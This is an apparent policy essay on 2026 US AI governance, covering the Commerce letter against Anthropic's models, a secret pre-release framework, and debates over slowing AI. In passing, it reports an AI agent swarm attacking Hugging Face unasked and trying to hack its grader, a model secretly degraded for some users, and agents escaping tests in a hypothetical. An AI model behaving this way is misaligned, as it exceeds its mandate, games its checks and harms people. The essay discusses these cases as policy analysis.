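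At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It required a license before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could have access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The company had no reliable way to tell which users were American, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

Amodei had recently argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, with protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Amodei presumably did not have in mind an export letter based on disputed facts.

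### How an "is informed" letter works

An "is informed" letter is a private notice from the Commerce Department telling one company that it needs a license for certain exports. The department's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A letter takes effect at once and can stay secret, whereas a new export rule normally has to be public and officials may have to invite comments on it first. The department has often used these letters to stop shipments of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and has sometimes published a general rule later, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

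The letter to Anthropic cited two powers, which the law firm behind Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identified as follows:

- The 2018 act lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- A regulation lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

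The restriction reaches employees through the deemed-export rule, which treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. If Mythos 5 is controlled technology, Anthropic needs a license before a Canadian engineer on a work visa can open it at the company's San Francisco office. The rule does not count permanent residents as foreign. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a control could lock out some of the researchers best able to repair the safeguards. The same bureau had relaxed its policy on selling H200 chips to China five months earlier.

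The Commerce Department did not need anyone else's agreement to send the letter. When a company applies for an export license, the State, Defense and Energy departments normally review the application. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that a letter requires no such review and that this one had received none, according to S&P Global's (2026) report on his testimony. Kessler would not say whether the order followed a complaint from the head of Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, but he said "it wasn't based on a phone call". He said officials had evaluated the risk, and he named CAISI as the office that makes such assessments.

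Applying the rule to customers is legally more doubtful than applying it to employees. A customer sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown noted that the bureau had said in three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have that power. Chinese developers who rent American chips in Malaysia benefit from the same gap.

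The government could argue that some of a model's answers about hacking might count as technology, which export law defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. But that would justify controls on those answers only. To ban all foreign use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block those answers, which was the point in dispute.

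The regulation behind the order concerns spies in countries such as China and Russia, so it is a weak basis for keeping a model from a Canadian. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it against all foreigners. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down. Rozenshtein still thought the legal theory plausible, and sounder than the one behind the supply-chain label, which the appeals court later upheld.

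Commerce had a narrower option. Mayer Brown suggested that the bureau could publish a temporary control listing the technical abilities that worry the government. The rule would have applied to every developer, and each could have checked its models against it before release.

### The withdrawal and the limits on GPT-5.6

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. It exempted selected organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos 5. It did not exempt anyone from the requirement for Fable 5.

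OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 the same day. The company had planned an open launch. It showed the model to the government first, however, and at the government's request it limited the initial release to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news". OpenAI described the arrangement as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

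| | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Required a license | Required a license | Asked for a limited release |
| Access from June 12 | None | None | Not yet announced |
| Access from June 26 | Selected organizations | None | Selected partners |
| End of the restriction | June 30 | June 30 | July 8, according to Axios |
| Length | 18 days | 18 days | 12 days |

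Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. By his account, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The last two promises kept officials involved in Anthropic's business after the controls ended. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and said it undercut global safety efforts.

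At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next lab come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path laid out in the June executive order.

Such a threat can work even if officials seldom carry it out. To use invented numbers, suppose a lab would gain $500 million in sales by releasing a model without waiting for a review. It sees a one-in-five chance that the government will respond with an order that costs it $3 billion. The expected loss is $600 million, so the lab waits, whether the review is voluntary or compulsory.

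### How opponents of regulation reacted

Ball responded on June 16 in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*. He imagined an America with a large drug industry and no Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company announces a drug that cures a cancer at one dose and kills at a slightly higher one, so it limits sales to approved patients. The government, which has boasted of not licensing drugs, offers to review new drugs before release if companies wish. The company decides its own study was enough and sells the drug without submitting it for review. A few patients are hospitalized. The company says the benefits outweigh the risks, and the government bans the drug indefinitely.

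In a few weeks, the United States went from almost no control over model releases to control that nearly every expert considered too strict. Ball blamed both Anthropic and the administration. He thought Anthropic had read the executive order too literally and, given its bitter dispute with the administration, should have known to get clear approval. He also wrote that every frontier developer now needed "an explicit green light". He said he could not pretend to be angry about this, because he had concluded when Trump signed the order that it created licensing in practice.

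Ball complained that the government's restrictions lacked the legal safeguards that apply to the FDA. When the FDA rejects a drug, a statute limits the reasons it may give, and the agency must explain its decision in writing and face appeals. Ball did not want an FDA for AI, but he did want Congress to pass a law that would restrain officials as well as companies, with private verifiers doing much of the technical work.

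Ball used another Fable controversy to explain which decisions belong to politicians. Anthropic had made the model secretly give worse answers to people doing certain AI research, then quickly dropped the practice after complaints. Ball thought this was a suitable question for politics because anyone can judge whether the practice is fair. Judging the seriousness of a gap in a model's safeguards takes time and expertise, and the officials who judged Fable had little of either and strongly disliked the company.

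The drug story makes the government look better than it should in one respect. Patients in the story were hurt, whereas officials moved against Fable after a demonstration and the public case for the order included no attack, so the order was precautionary. A reader of the essay asked what Anthropic should have done, since it had already briefed the government on Mythos and restricted access to it for weeks. Ball's advice to tread carefully is hard for a company to follow when nobody has written down what officials want. Ball's move to OpenAI became public two days after the essay appeared, but the essay criticized the administration at least as much as it did Anthropic.

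Tyler Cowen, a free-market economist at George Mason University, was more alarmed. He wrote in The Free Press that the government had crossed a new line and that such a move "could cripple AI progress in the U.S. and around the world". He thought it was debatable how dangerous Fable was, even with some of its safeguards bypassed. Cowen disclosed in the article that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board.

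In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, Rinehart (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that developers used to train, test and freely release their models, but that an "ad hoc licensing regime" was replacing that system. He thought the Commerce Department had strong-armed Anthropic into changing its safety practices. Companies were still formally free to release models, but in his view a model now counted as secure "when the government says so".

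Sacks gave the main defense of the order from the deregulatory side, presenting it as a reluctant last resort against a company that would not fix a grave flaw. Three weeks earlier, he had helped stop the signing of a voluntary testing order because he feared it would become a licensing requirement. The two positions are compatible if one thinks the government should intervene in releases only in an emergency. But someone must still decide what counts as an emergency, and the letter gave that decision to one department.

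Many technology companies had supported Trump because he promised to leave AI alone. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that by the end of June, some people in the industry were longing for the Biden administration's rules, which had at least been public.

### The unpublished framework

In mid-July, officials had not yet finished the voluntary framework that the June executive order called for, but CNBC reported that the administration was already choosing which companies could use new frontier models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)).

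On August 3, the administration announced that the framework was ready but did not publish it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and proposed edits in late July, according to Politico reporting cited by Fortune (2026). The framework was supposed to set the terms on which the government sees an unreleased model, including confidentiality, cybersecurity and protection for trade secrets. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the executive order makes the hacking tests classified, but not the framework.

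Trump's AI framework exempts open models from its voluntary review, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The review therefore covers closed American models but not open Chinese ones such as Kimi K3, although Chinese labs were unlikely to volunteer for an American review anyway.

Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy also favors large, established companies. The big labs have read the rules and helped to edit them, while most open-source developers were left out of the preview. A startup planning its first frontier model cannot find out what the government will require. The largest firms gained this advantage without a statute, though conservatives who fear regulatory capture usually expect it to come from one.

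In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to release the document, Semafor reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that public debate would help the government keep its lead over China. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already sued under the Freedom of Information Act on September 1. It complained that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could have them, without any law authorizing it to do so (Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026)).

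The government answered on October 30 that it would release nothing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it had reached an agreement with the nonprofit in September over the request. But officials did have to list what they were withholding, which came to 30 records and 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list:

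- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated July 31. Its title is "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".
- Another seven-page document is a draft executive order from May 24. Officials identified it as the record that covers the framework's legal authority.
- The other 28 records, dated June 25 to September 17, are messages to AI labs naming the partners cleared to use a covered model before its release.

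The officials said they had drawn the partners' names from confidential customer lists the government had received. This suggests that labs propose customers and the government decides which ones get early access. The first message is dated the day before OpenAI's limited launch and five weeks before the framework, so officials were clearing customers before they had finished writing the rules for doing so. The executive order did say that developers and the government would choose partners together, and a list of approved names does not show how often officials rejected one.

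Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, made the fullest case that all this amounts to licensing. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the steps together created a license, though no single one did, because officials now set the standard a model must meet, decide who gets it early and influence when the public can have it. Conner warned that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other. But he thought the action against Mythos might have been legitimate, and he wanted Congress to allow temporary restrictions with public disclosure and court review.

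The evidence of government restriction is strongest for early access, because the government's own list records the clearances. It is weaker for public releases, where it consists mainly of the June order, the GPT-5.6 launch and Kessler's warning. A developer that ignored the framework would break no known law, but it would have good reason to expect a letter from the government. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether a participating lab may share a model with foreign governments.

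### Missing rules or a political grudge

Officials who opposed regulation seem to have used the fastest power available because they had no statute for dangerous models. There was no agreed threshold, procedure or appeal when Mythos, and later the report about Fable, quite suddenly persuaded them that the danger was real. The fastest powers tend to have the fewest safeguards against misuse. At the July hearing, for example, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", while defending a private letter that had taken two leading models off the market.

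The rival explanation is that the administration wanted to hurt Anthropic. The company's leaders donate to Democrats, and it had quarreled with the White House over chip exports and state AI laws. Ball told EconTalk that senior officials almost always mentioned Anthropic's politics when they discussed the supply-chain label. Hegseth celebrated the June 12 order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities. In the spring, Sacks had judged OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to be about as capable as Mythos and praised OpenAI for releasing it widely. The strongest evidence for this explanation is the California judge's finding of retaliation, although it concerns the Pentagon's label, not the export order.

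But hostility to Anthropic cannot explain why the government also delayed GPT-5.6. OpenAI had signed its own agreement with the Pentagon, and officials still asked it for a limited release. The government lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks, which would be surprising if its main aim had been to destroy the company.

Officials gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI a request. The difference could reflect favoritism, or it could be because OpenAI agreed to what officials asked while Anthropic, at least by Sacks's account, refused. It would help to see how officials responded if a company they liked refused. Kessler's remark implies that such a company would get a letter too, but nobody has tested this.

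A grudge against Anthropic probably made the June order harsher, but it could influence the order only because there was no statute. A law like the one Ball wanted would have required officials to give their reasons in writing and defend them on appeal, even if they disliked the company.

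## The argument over slowing AI development, September to December 2026

The June order against Anthropic kept finished models from customers. Slowing development would go further, because a lab would have to either delay training its next model or improve its models more gradually. AGI-aware conservatives are still less willing to support a slowdown than any other intervention. Trump rejected it in September, and by early December neither he nor his advisers had endorsed it.

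Elon Musk is the clearest exception on the right, though his record is mixed. He signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, but later reportedly helped persuade Trump to call off the May testing order. In September 2026, he responded favorably to a proposal to slow down. Steve Bannon and other populists want to stop superintelligence altogether, but they never favored laissez-faire.

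### What the labs proposed

In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, including Dario Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), critics of the statement suspected regulatory capture, thought the signers naive about China, and asked why the industry needed Washington's help to stop work it could stop by itself.

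Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made the fullest case in September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

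1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

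The second step partly answers the critics' question. A lab that slows down alone loses ground to the others, and Amodei noted that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Competitors that agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law.

Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety research before models reached critical levels of ability, without halting training. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and would control the pace of frontier AI more generally.

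On November 30, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research would continue, and as an experiment the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

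The delay probably postpones dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, because Anthropic's research continues and its rivals keep training models. That is a good argument for Amodei's second step and an equally good one against any lab slowing down alone.

OpenAI made a different proposal the same day. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wanted labs to agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

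They suggested perplexity as the yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Critics had made a similar complaint about SB 1047's compute threshold.

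### Trump's answer and the White House Accord

Trump had mostly dismissed worries about AI as fearmongering (Hallas, 2026, *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*). According to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026), Trump and his allies regard the labs' concerns as overblown or self-serving, and see AI leadership as central to the contest with China. On September 29, he promised never to hold back a technology that he expects to surpass the industrial revolution (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

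That afternoon he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signers were Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Rugaber and colleagues and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describe four layers of control:

- internal controls on the company's models;
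- internal monitoring of whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor who checks them too;
- a committee of the company's board that evaluates the auditors' reports.

The one-page accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". None of its layers limits how fast a company may train models. It says that codifying the steps in law may make sense "over time". The outside audits resemble what Illinois now requires and what Ball had wanted, but no body licenses the auditors, and companies face no penalty for ignoring them. Rugaber and colleagues noted the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to.

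The signers disagreed about what they had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". OpenAI had just halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and Altman said that week that the company was pacing its own progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". A lab can therefore slow down under the accord, but the accord does not require it to.

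In an October 1 Townhall column, *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race*, Ossowski (2026) presented Trump as the champion of open competition against leading firms that wanted to slow it. This view has some merit. Karpf (2026), who favors regulation and is no ally of Trump's, also pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei proposed to slow a race his own company was winning. If every lab slows by the same amount, the leader stays in front. But Anthropic's own delay gives its rivals six weeks to catch up, which is hard to explain as a defense of its lead.

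Trump's tone had changed somewhat by November. On November 20, the day after he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said the two leaders "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI. The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) also quotes him as saying of superintelligence, "It may be too super." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. That limits how armies use AI but does not restrict how fast labs can train it.

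### The race and the campaign for safeguards

Some conservative writers accept that AI is dangerous and still want to race China to develop it. Laffin (2026), in *America couldn't govern AI if it wanted to*, argued that regulation requires a shared morality that Americans no longer have. He thinks the realistic course is to "beat China and pray that catastrophes are small". His position is stranger than Trump's because he treats catastrophes as a serious possibility. He also assumes that a country too divided to write safety rules can still win a long technological contest and use the victory well.

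Others put their hopes in the Super Intelligence Force that Trump formed in October. Frances Townsend, formerly George W. Bush's homeland security adviser, argued in a piece that RealClearPolitics listed as *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026) that the Force could strengthen national security. Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, saw little prospect of resolving the debate between safety and innovation, so they asked the Force to prepare in case precautions fail. The Force has 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do, reportedly including how it should respond to AI incidents. If the 120 days began when Trump announced the Force, its report is due around the end of January 2027.

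Groups on the other side are also spending money. In July, Public First Action, an AI safety group, announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*. Anthropic had given the group $20 million in February, so the campaign is weak evidence that conservatives are changing their minds on their own. They may still be receptive, since a large majority of Republican voters in the Future of Life Institute's poll already wanted the government to test models before release. But a voter can support safeguards such as testing without wanting AI development to slow down.

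### How a hotline differs from a limit

The Foundation for American Innovation took a position between these groups. On October 21 it published "The U.S.-China Hotline for Super Intelligence Is a Great Step Forward". The two governments had agreed on the hotline during Xi's visit to Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as describing a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a dialogue on risks and benefits that would meet by November. The Chinese version uses "AI" instead of "SI".

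By mid-November the U.S. and Chinese governments were still developing the direct alert channel. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), it would cover serious incidents involving either country's most advanced models, and the two governments also planned to exchange good practices for testing.

If a Chinese company's agents broke out of a test and started shutting down hospital computers in Texas, Beijing could use a hotline to tell Washington that the attack was an accident and explain how to stop the agents. American officials would then be less likely to mistake it for an act of war. Under a limit, the company might never have trained agents that capable, or might have had to show first that it could contain them.

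A hotline also requires much less trust than a limit on AI development. The United States would lose little if China lied on a call, but it might lose its lead if China secretly broke a limit that American labs were keeping. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they agreed to limit long-range missiles. By then each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, but nobody has an equally good way to count training runs.

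| Measure | What it involves | Effect on the pace of training |
|---|---|---|
| US-China hotline | Governments warn each other of serious incidents | None |
| White House Accord | Companies accept controls, audits and board review | None unless a company chooses to wait |
| Anthropic's delay | One company starts pretraining at least six weeks late | Probably small |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Labs show safeguards before passing each level | Potentially large, if every lab takes part |

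In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted that the September summit produced no formal AI agreement despite the plans for an incident line. Several specialists had advised against more ambitious goals for now. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) wanted the two countries to exchange technical practices instead of negotiating arms control, and to exclude export controls from the talks. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026) concluded that binding agreements "with real teeth" were probably out of reach and recommended that each country reduce risks at home for its own sake.

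So a conservative can support the hotline without giving up anything in the race, and the foundation's other positions are consistent with that. In August it had asked Congress to tighten chip controls on China. When Hammond renamed its AI program in November, he called the period ahead "exciting, dangerous, and truly uncharted territory" and said progress showed no signs of slowing. The work he listed included studies of cyberattacks on sewer systems, AI's threat to encryption, and agents with "secret loyalties" that could compromise government computers. This work was meant to prepare the country for superintelligence, and he did not call for more time.

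### Why people who expect AGI disagree about speed

Racers and pacers can agree that AGI is near and will bring great power. A racer concludes that the first country to build it may gain a permanent advantage over its rival. If China will keep going whatever Americans do, every month of American delay helps China.

A pacer starts from the same forecast and worries that too little time remains for safety research. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that safety progress takes time even if AI systems do most of the research. If the builders lose control of a superintelligence, they do not get the power they were racing for, and it makes little difference which country they are in.

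How much the US would lose by slowing AI development depends partly on the size of its lead over China. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* assumes that the US has ten times China's compute and that safety laws add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training. American labs could then train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, only slightly smaller than they could without the laws. A slowdown would reduce the lead far more than the safety laws in this calculation.

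Aschenbrenner estimated that effective compute grows tenfold a year. If China keeps up that rate, a tenfold American lead amounts to one year. A six-week halt by every American lab would cut the lead to about 7.7-fold, and a year's halt would let China catch up, at least until the Americans resumed work with their larger stock of chips. The "extra year or two" that Amodei wants could therefore erase the lead unless China also slows or the lead grows. This is why he pairs pacing with chip controls. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he worried that two evenly matched countries would both keep pushing ahead and that almost nothing would restrain either.

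The case for slowing down depends on how likely losing control of AI is, how much a slowdown would erode the lead over China, and whether China's own slowdown could be verified. Suppose, for illustration, that a slowdown halves the chance of losing control but adds three percentage points to the chance that China gets to superintelligence first, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Slowing down then makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of losing control above 6 percent. At 20 percent, a slowdown would remove ten points of risk and add three, whereas at 1 percent it would remove only half a point. If inspectors could confirm that China was slowing too, so that the added risk fell to half a point, the threshold would drop to 1 percent.

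Trump's remarks suggest that the premise that matters most to him is that AI poses little danger. He said in September that the US was "leading by a lot", and a large lead makes it less risky to slow down. If he also thought that losing control was likely, he would have reason to give up some of that lead for safety. Instead, when asked about cooperating with China, he said, "Why would I want to do anything?" That makes sense only if he thinks the danger is small. Laffin, by contrast, expects some catastrophes but doubts that anyone can govern AI, so better verification might change his mind, but a larger lead would not.

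People who want to race and people who want to slow down therefore disagree mainly about how likely humans are to lose control of AI. Verification matters most to people who already take that danger seriously and have to decide whether to slow down alone. In December 2025, Ball thought a model was quite unlikely to turn on humanity of its own accord, a view that favors racing unless slowing down has very little downside.

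In the attack on Hugging Face, agents pursued a goal outside the laboratory in ways their developer had not intended, which is a reason not to be complacent. The attack does not establish that stronger agents will behave as badly. Amodei assumes in his warning that a more capable swarm would be about as misaligned, but labs might improve their models' behavior as fast as their abilities. However, he wants the extra time to make that improvement, and anyone who relies on it to justify racing needs some reason to think it will come in time.

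## Whether these positions fit with opposition to precautionary rules

People who want to race China to superintelligence and people who want to slow down both ask the state to act against a danger before its worst effects occur, though they disagree about which danger is greater. This is awkward for AGI-aware conservatives. They often object to rules for AI labs because nobody has shown the harm the rules would prevent, yet many of them support controls on chip sales because of what China might do with the chips.

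### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the idea that governments should guard against possible harm without waiting for proof. It comes from environmental policy and has a weak form and a strong form.

The best-known statement of the weak form is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It says that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental harm, so a measure must still be worth its cost.

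Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, whoever wants to do something risky must first show that it is safe. In 1998, a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, wrote that the proponent of an activity, not the public, should bear the burden of proof.

The standard critique is *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), by the law professor Cass Sunstein. He did not object to the weak form, but argued that the strong form gives no guidance, because refusing to act creates risks too. One of his examples was arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, the existing limit might have been killing more than 100 people a year. A stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six. Costly rules also make people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. By one disputed estimate, every $7 million of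 regulatory cost leads to one death, so the stricter limit could itself kill about 29 people a year. A regulator who refuses to risk any lives could therefore neither adopt the stricter limit nor keep the existing one.

Sunstein wanted regulators to weigh all the risks against each other and to consider unlikely catastrophes carefully. Sachs (2011) defended the strong form of the precautionary principle, arguing that it could guide efforts to strengthen the federal law on toxic chemicals. The strong form probably works best in cases like that, where the manufacturer can run the tests and the public can wait for the results. Sunstein's approach suits AI better, because both sides of the AI debate believe that waiting could be dangerous.

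American officials have long taken a middle position. In 2002 John Graham, who reviewed regulations for President George W. Bush, said the government supported precaution in managing risks but considered a universal precautionary principle mythical, "like a unicorn" (quoted in Sunstein 2003, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*). A conservative who expects AGI can take the same position, but then has to explain why some cases deserve precaution and others do not.

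### Five questions to ask of each measure

Five questions help to compare the measures:

- Whom does the measure restrain?
- Has anyone shown the harm, or is it a forecast?
- Who has to prove their case, the government or the company?
- Are the criteria public?
- What harm is the measure supposed to prevent?

A measure is precautionary if it restrains someone because of a forecast. It resembles the strong form of the precautionary principle if that person must also prove that the activity is safe. It is safety regulation, whatever officials call it, if it restrains an American developer to prevent harm from that developer's own models. Whether the criteria are public doesn't affect either classification, but it matters to anyone who fears arbitrary government.

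| Measure | Whom it restrains | Harm | Burden of proof | Public criteria | Harm to prevent | Safety regulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls on China | Chipmakers and Chinese buyers | Mostly forecast | On the exporter, for the best chips | Mostly | Growth of Chinese power | No |
| Help with lab security | Nobody | Partly shown | None | None set | Theft by foreign spies | No |
| Data-center support | Nobody, unless it overrides local refusals | Forecast | None | Yes, with wide official discretion | Shortage of computing power | No |
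| Transparency rules | Large developers | Forecast | On the state, to impose a fine | Yes | Catastrophes involving AI | Yes, openly |
| Voluntary testing | Nobody on paper, developers in practice | Ability shown, attacks forecast | On developers, in practice | No | Hacking with American models | In practice |
| June 2026 letter | Anthropic and its customers | Flaw reported, attacks forecast | On Anthropic | No | Hacking with Anthropic's models | Yes |

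### Which measures are safety regulation under another name

Critics often say that the administration regulates AI safety while calling it national security, and they are right about the June letter. The letter relied on a regulation about foreign spies, but officials acted because of a gap in Fable 5's safeguards and lifted the controls once Anthropic promised to deal with security risks. If the only worry had been Chinese or Russian spies, the government would have had no reason to keep the model from ordinary Americans. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* similarly complained that officials had used narrow export powers to ban Americans from using an American model at home.

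The letter was also harsher than a conventional safety rule. Kevin Hassett's idea of approving models like drugs would have required companies to prove their models safe before release, according to Lawfare. That is the strong form of the precautionary principle, but a drug company at least knows what proof the regulator wants. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, in the free-market newsletter Out of Control, compared the June order to the Food and Drug Administration suddenly telling everyone to stop drinking milk without saying why.

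Voluntary testing is harder to judge. Developers may formally decline it, which would make it a service rather than a regulation, but Anthropic's experience and a Commerce Department official's July warning to Congress have made refusing look risky. The charge is therefore mostly right for labs whose models are good enough at hacking to qualify, and wrong for everyone else.

Chip controls differ from precautionary rules because they depend on the buyer. The same Nvidia chip is legal to sell in Texas but needs a license for Shenzhen, so the controls can hardly reflect a judgment that the chip is unsafe. Help with lab security and support for data centers don't restrain developers. If Congress made security standards compulsory, however, they would partly conflict with opposition to precautionary rules. A stolen model could reach terrorists as well as a rival army, so the same rule would serve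 both safety and national security.

Transparency rules are openly a form of safety regulation, so conservatives who expect AGI and accept these rules, as Ball does, have already accepted some domestic precautionary regulation.

### Critics who apply one standard throughout

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute would put the burden of proof on the regulator in nearly every case. In his book *Permissionless Innovation*, he argued that policies built around worst-case scenarios prevent best-case outcomes. He would let people build by default and leave courts and existing laws to deal with any harm that occurs. Testifying at a House subcommittee hearing on "White House Overreach on AI", he proposed a national framework modeled on Congress's light, bipartisan approach to the internet in the 1990s.

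Thierer has applied this standard to his own side. Writing for the R Street Institute, he and Nicholas Thielman attacked Senator Sanders's AI wealth fund, but they noted that Trump and Sam Altman had also shown interest in giving the public a stake in AI, and said Congress should reject every version. They objected, among other things, that Sanders would tax receipts instead of profits. Under a 50 percent tax, a lab that took in $10 billion and spent $15 billion would owe the government $5 billion on top of its $5 billion loss.

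Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, used Thierer as their example of a writer who would let the market handle AI. They warned that experts often fail to take exponential growth seriously until it is too late to respond well. The International Energy Agency, for instance, repeatedly predicted that solar power's growth would level off or slow, while the industry kept growing by about 25 percent a year. An industry growing at that rate becomes more than nine times as large in a decade. They conceded that AI will be unusually difficult to regulate well.

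Thierer (2025) told another House subcommittee in April 2025 that he was "as stunned as all of you" by how fast China had caught up in AI. Someone who distrusts forecasts can take that surprise as a reason not to base rules on them, but it is equally a reason not to count on having time to respond. Thierer has the stronger case on harms that courts can remedy, such as a faulty product or a fraud, but a much weaker one on an engineered pandemic, where lawsuits come too late.

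The populists come close to applying precaution everywhere. Steve Bannon signed a statement against superintelligence that applies the strong form of the precautionary principle, making any restart depend on scientific agreement, and also requires public support. Senator Hawley opposes chip sales to China and also wants limits on AI companies at home. In 2025 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would bar companies from releasing advanced models unless they took part in an Energy Department testing program. Populists can fairly ask why a conservative who would restrict Nvidia to protect national security would let OpenAI put it at risk.

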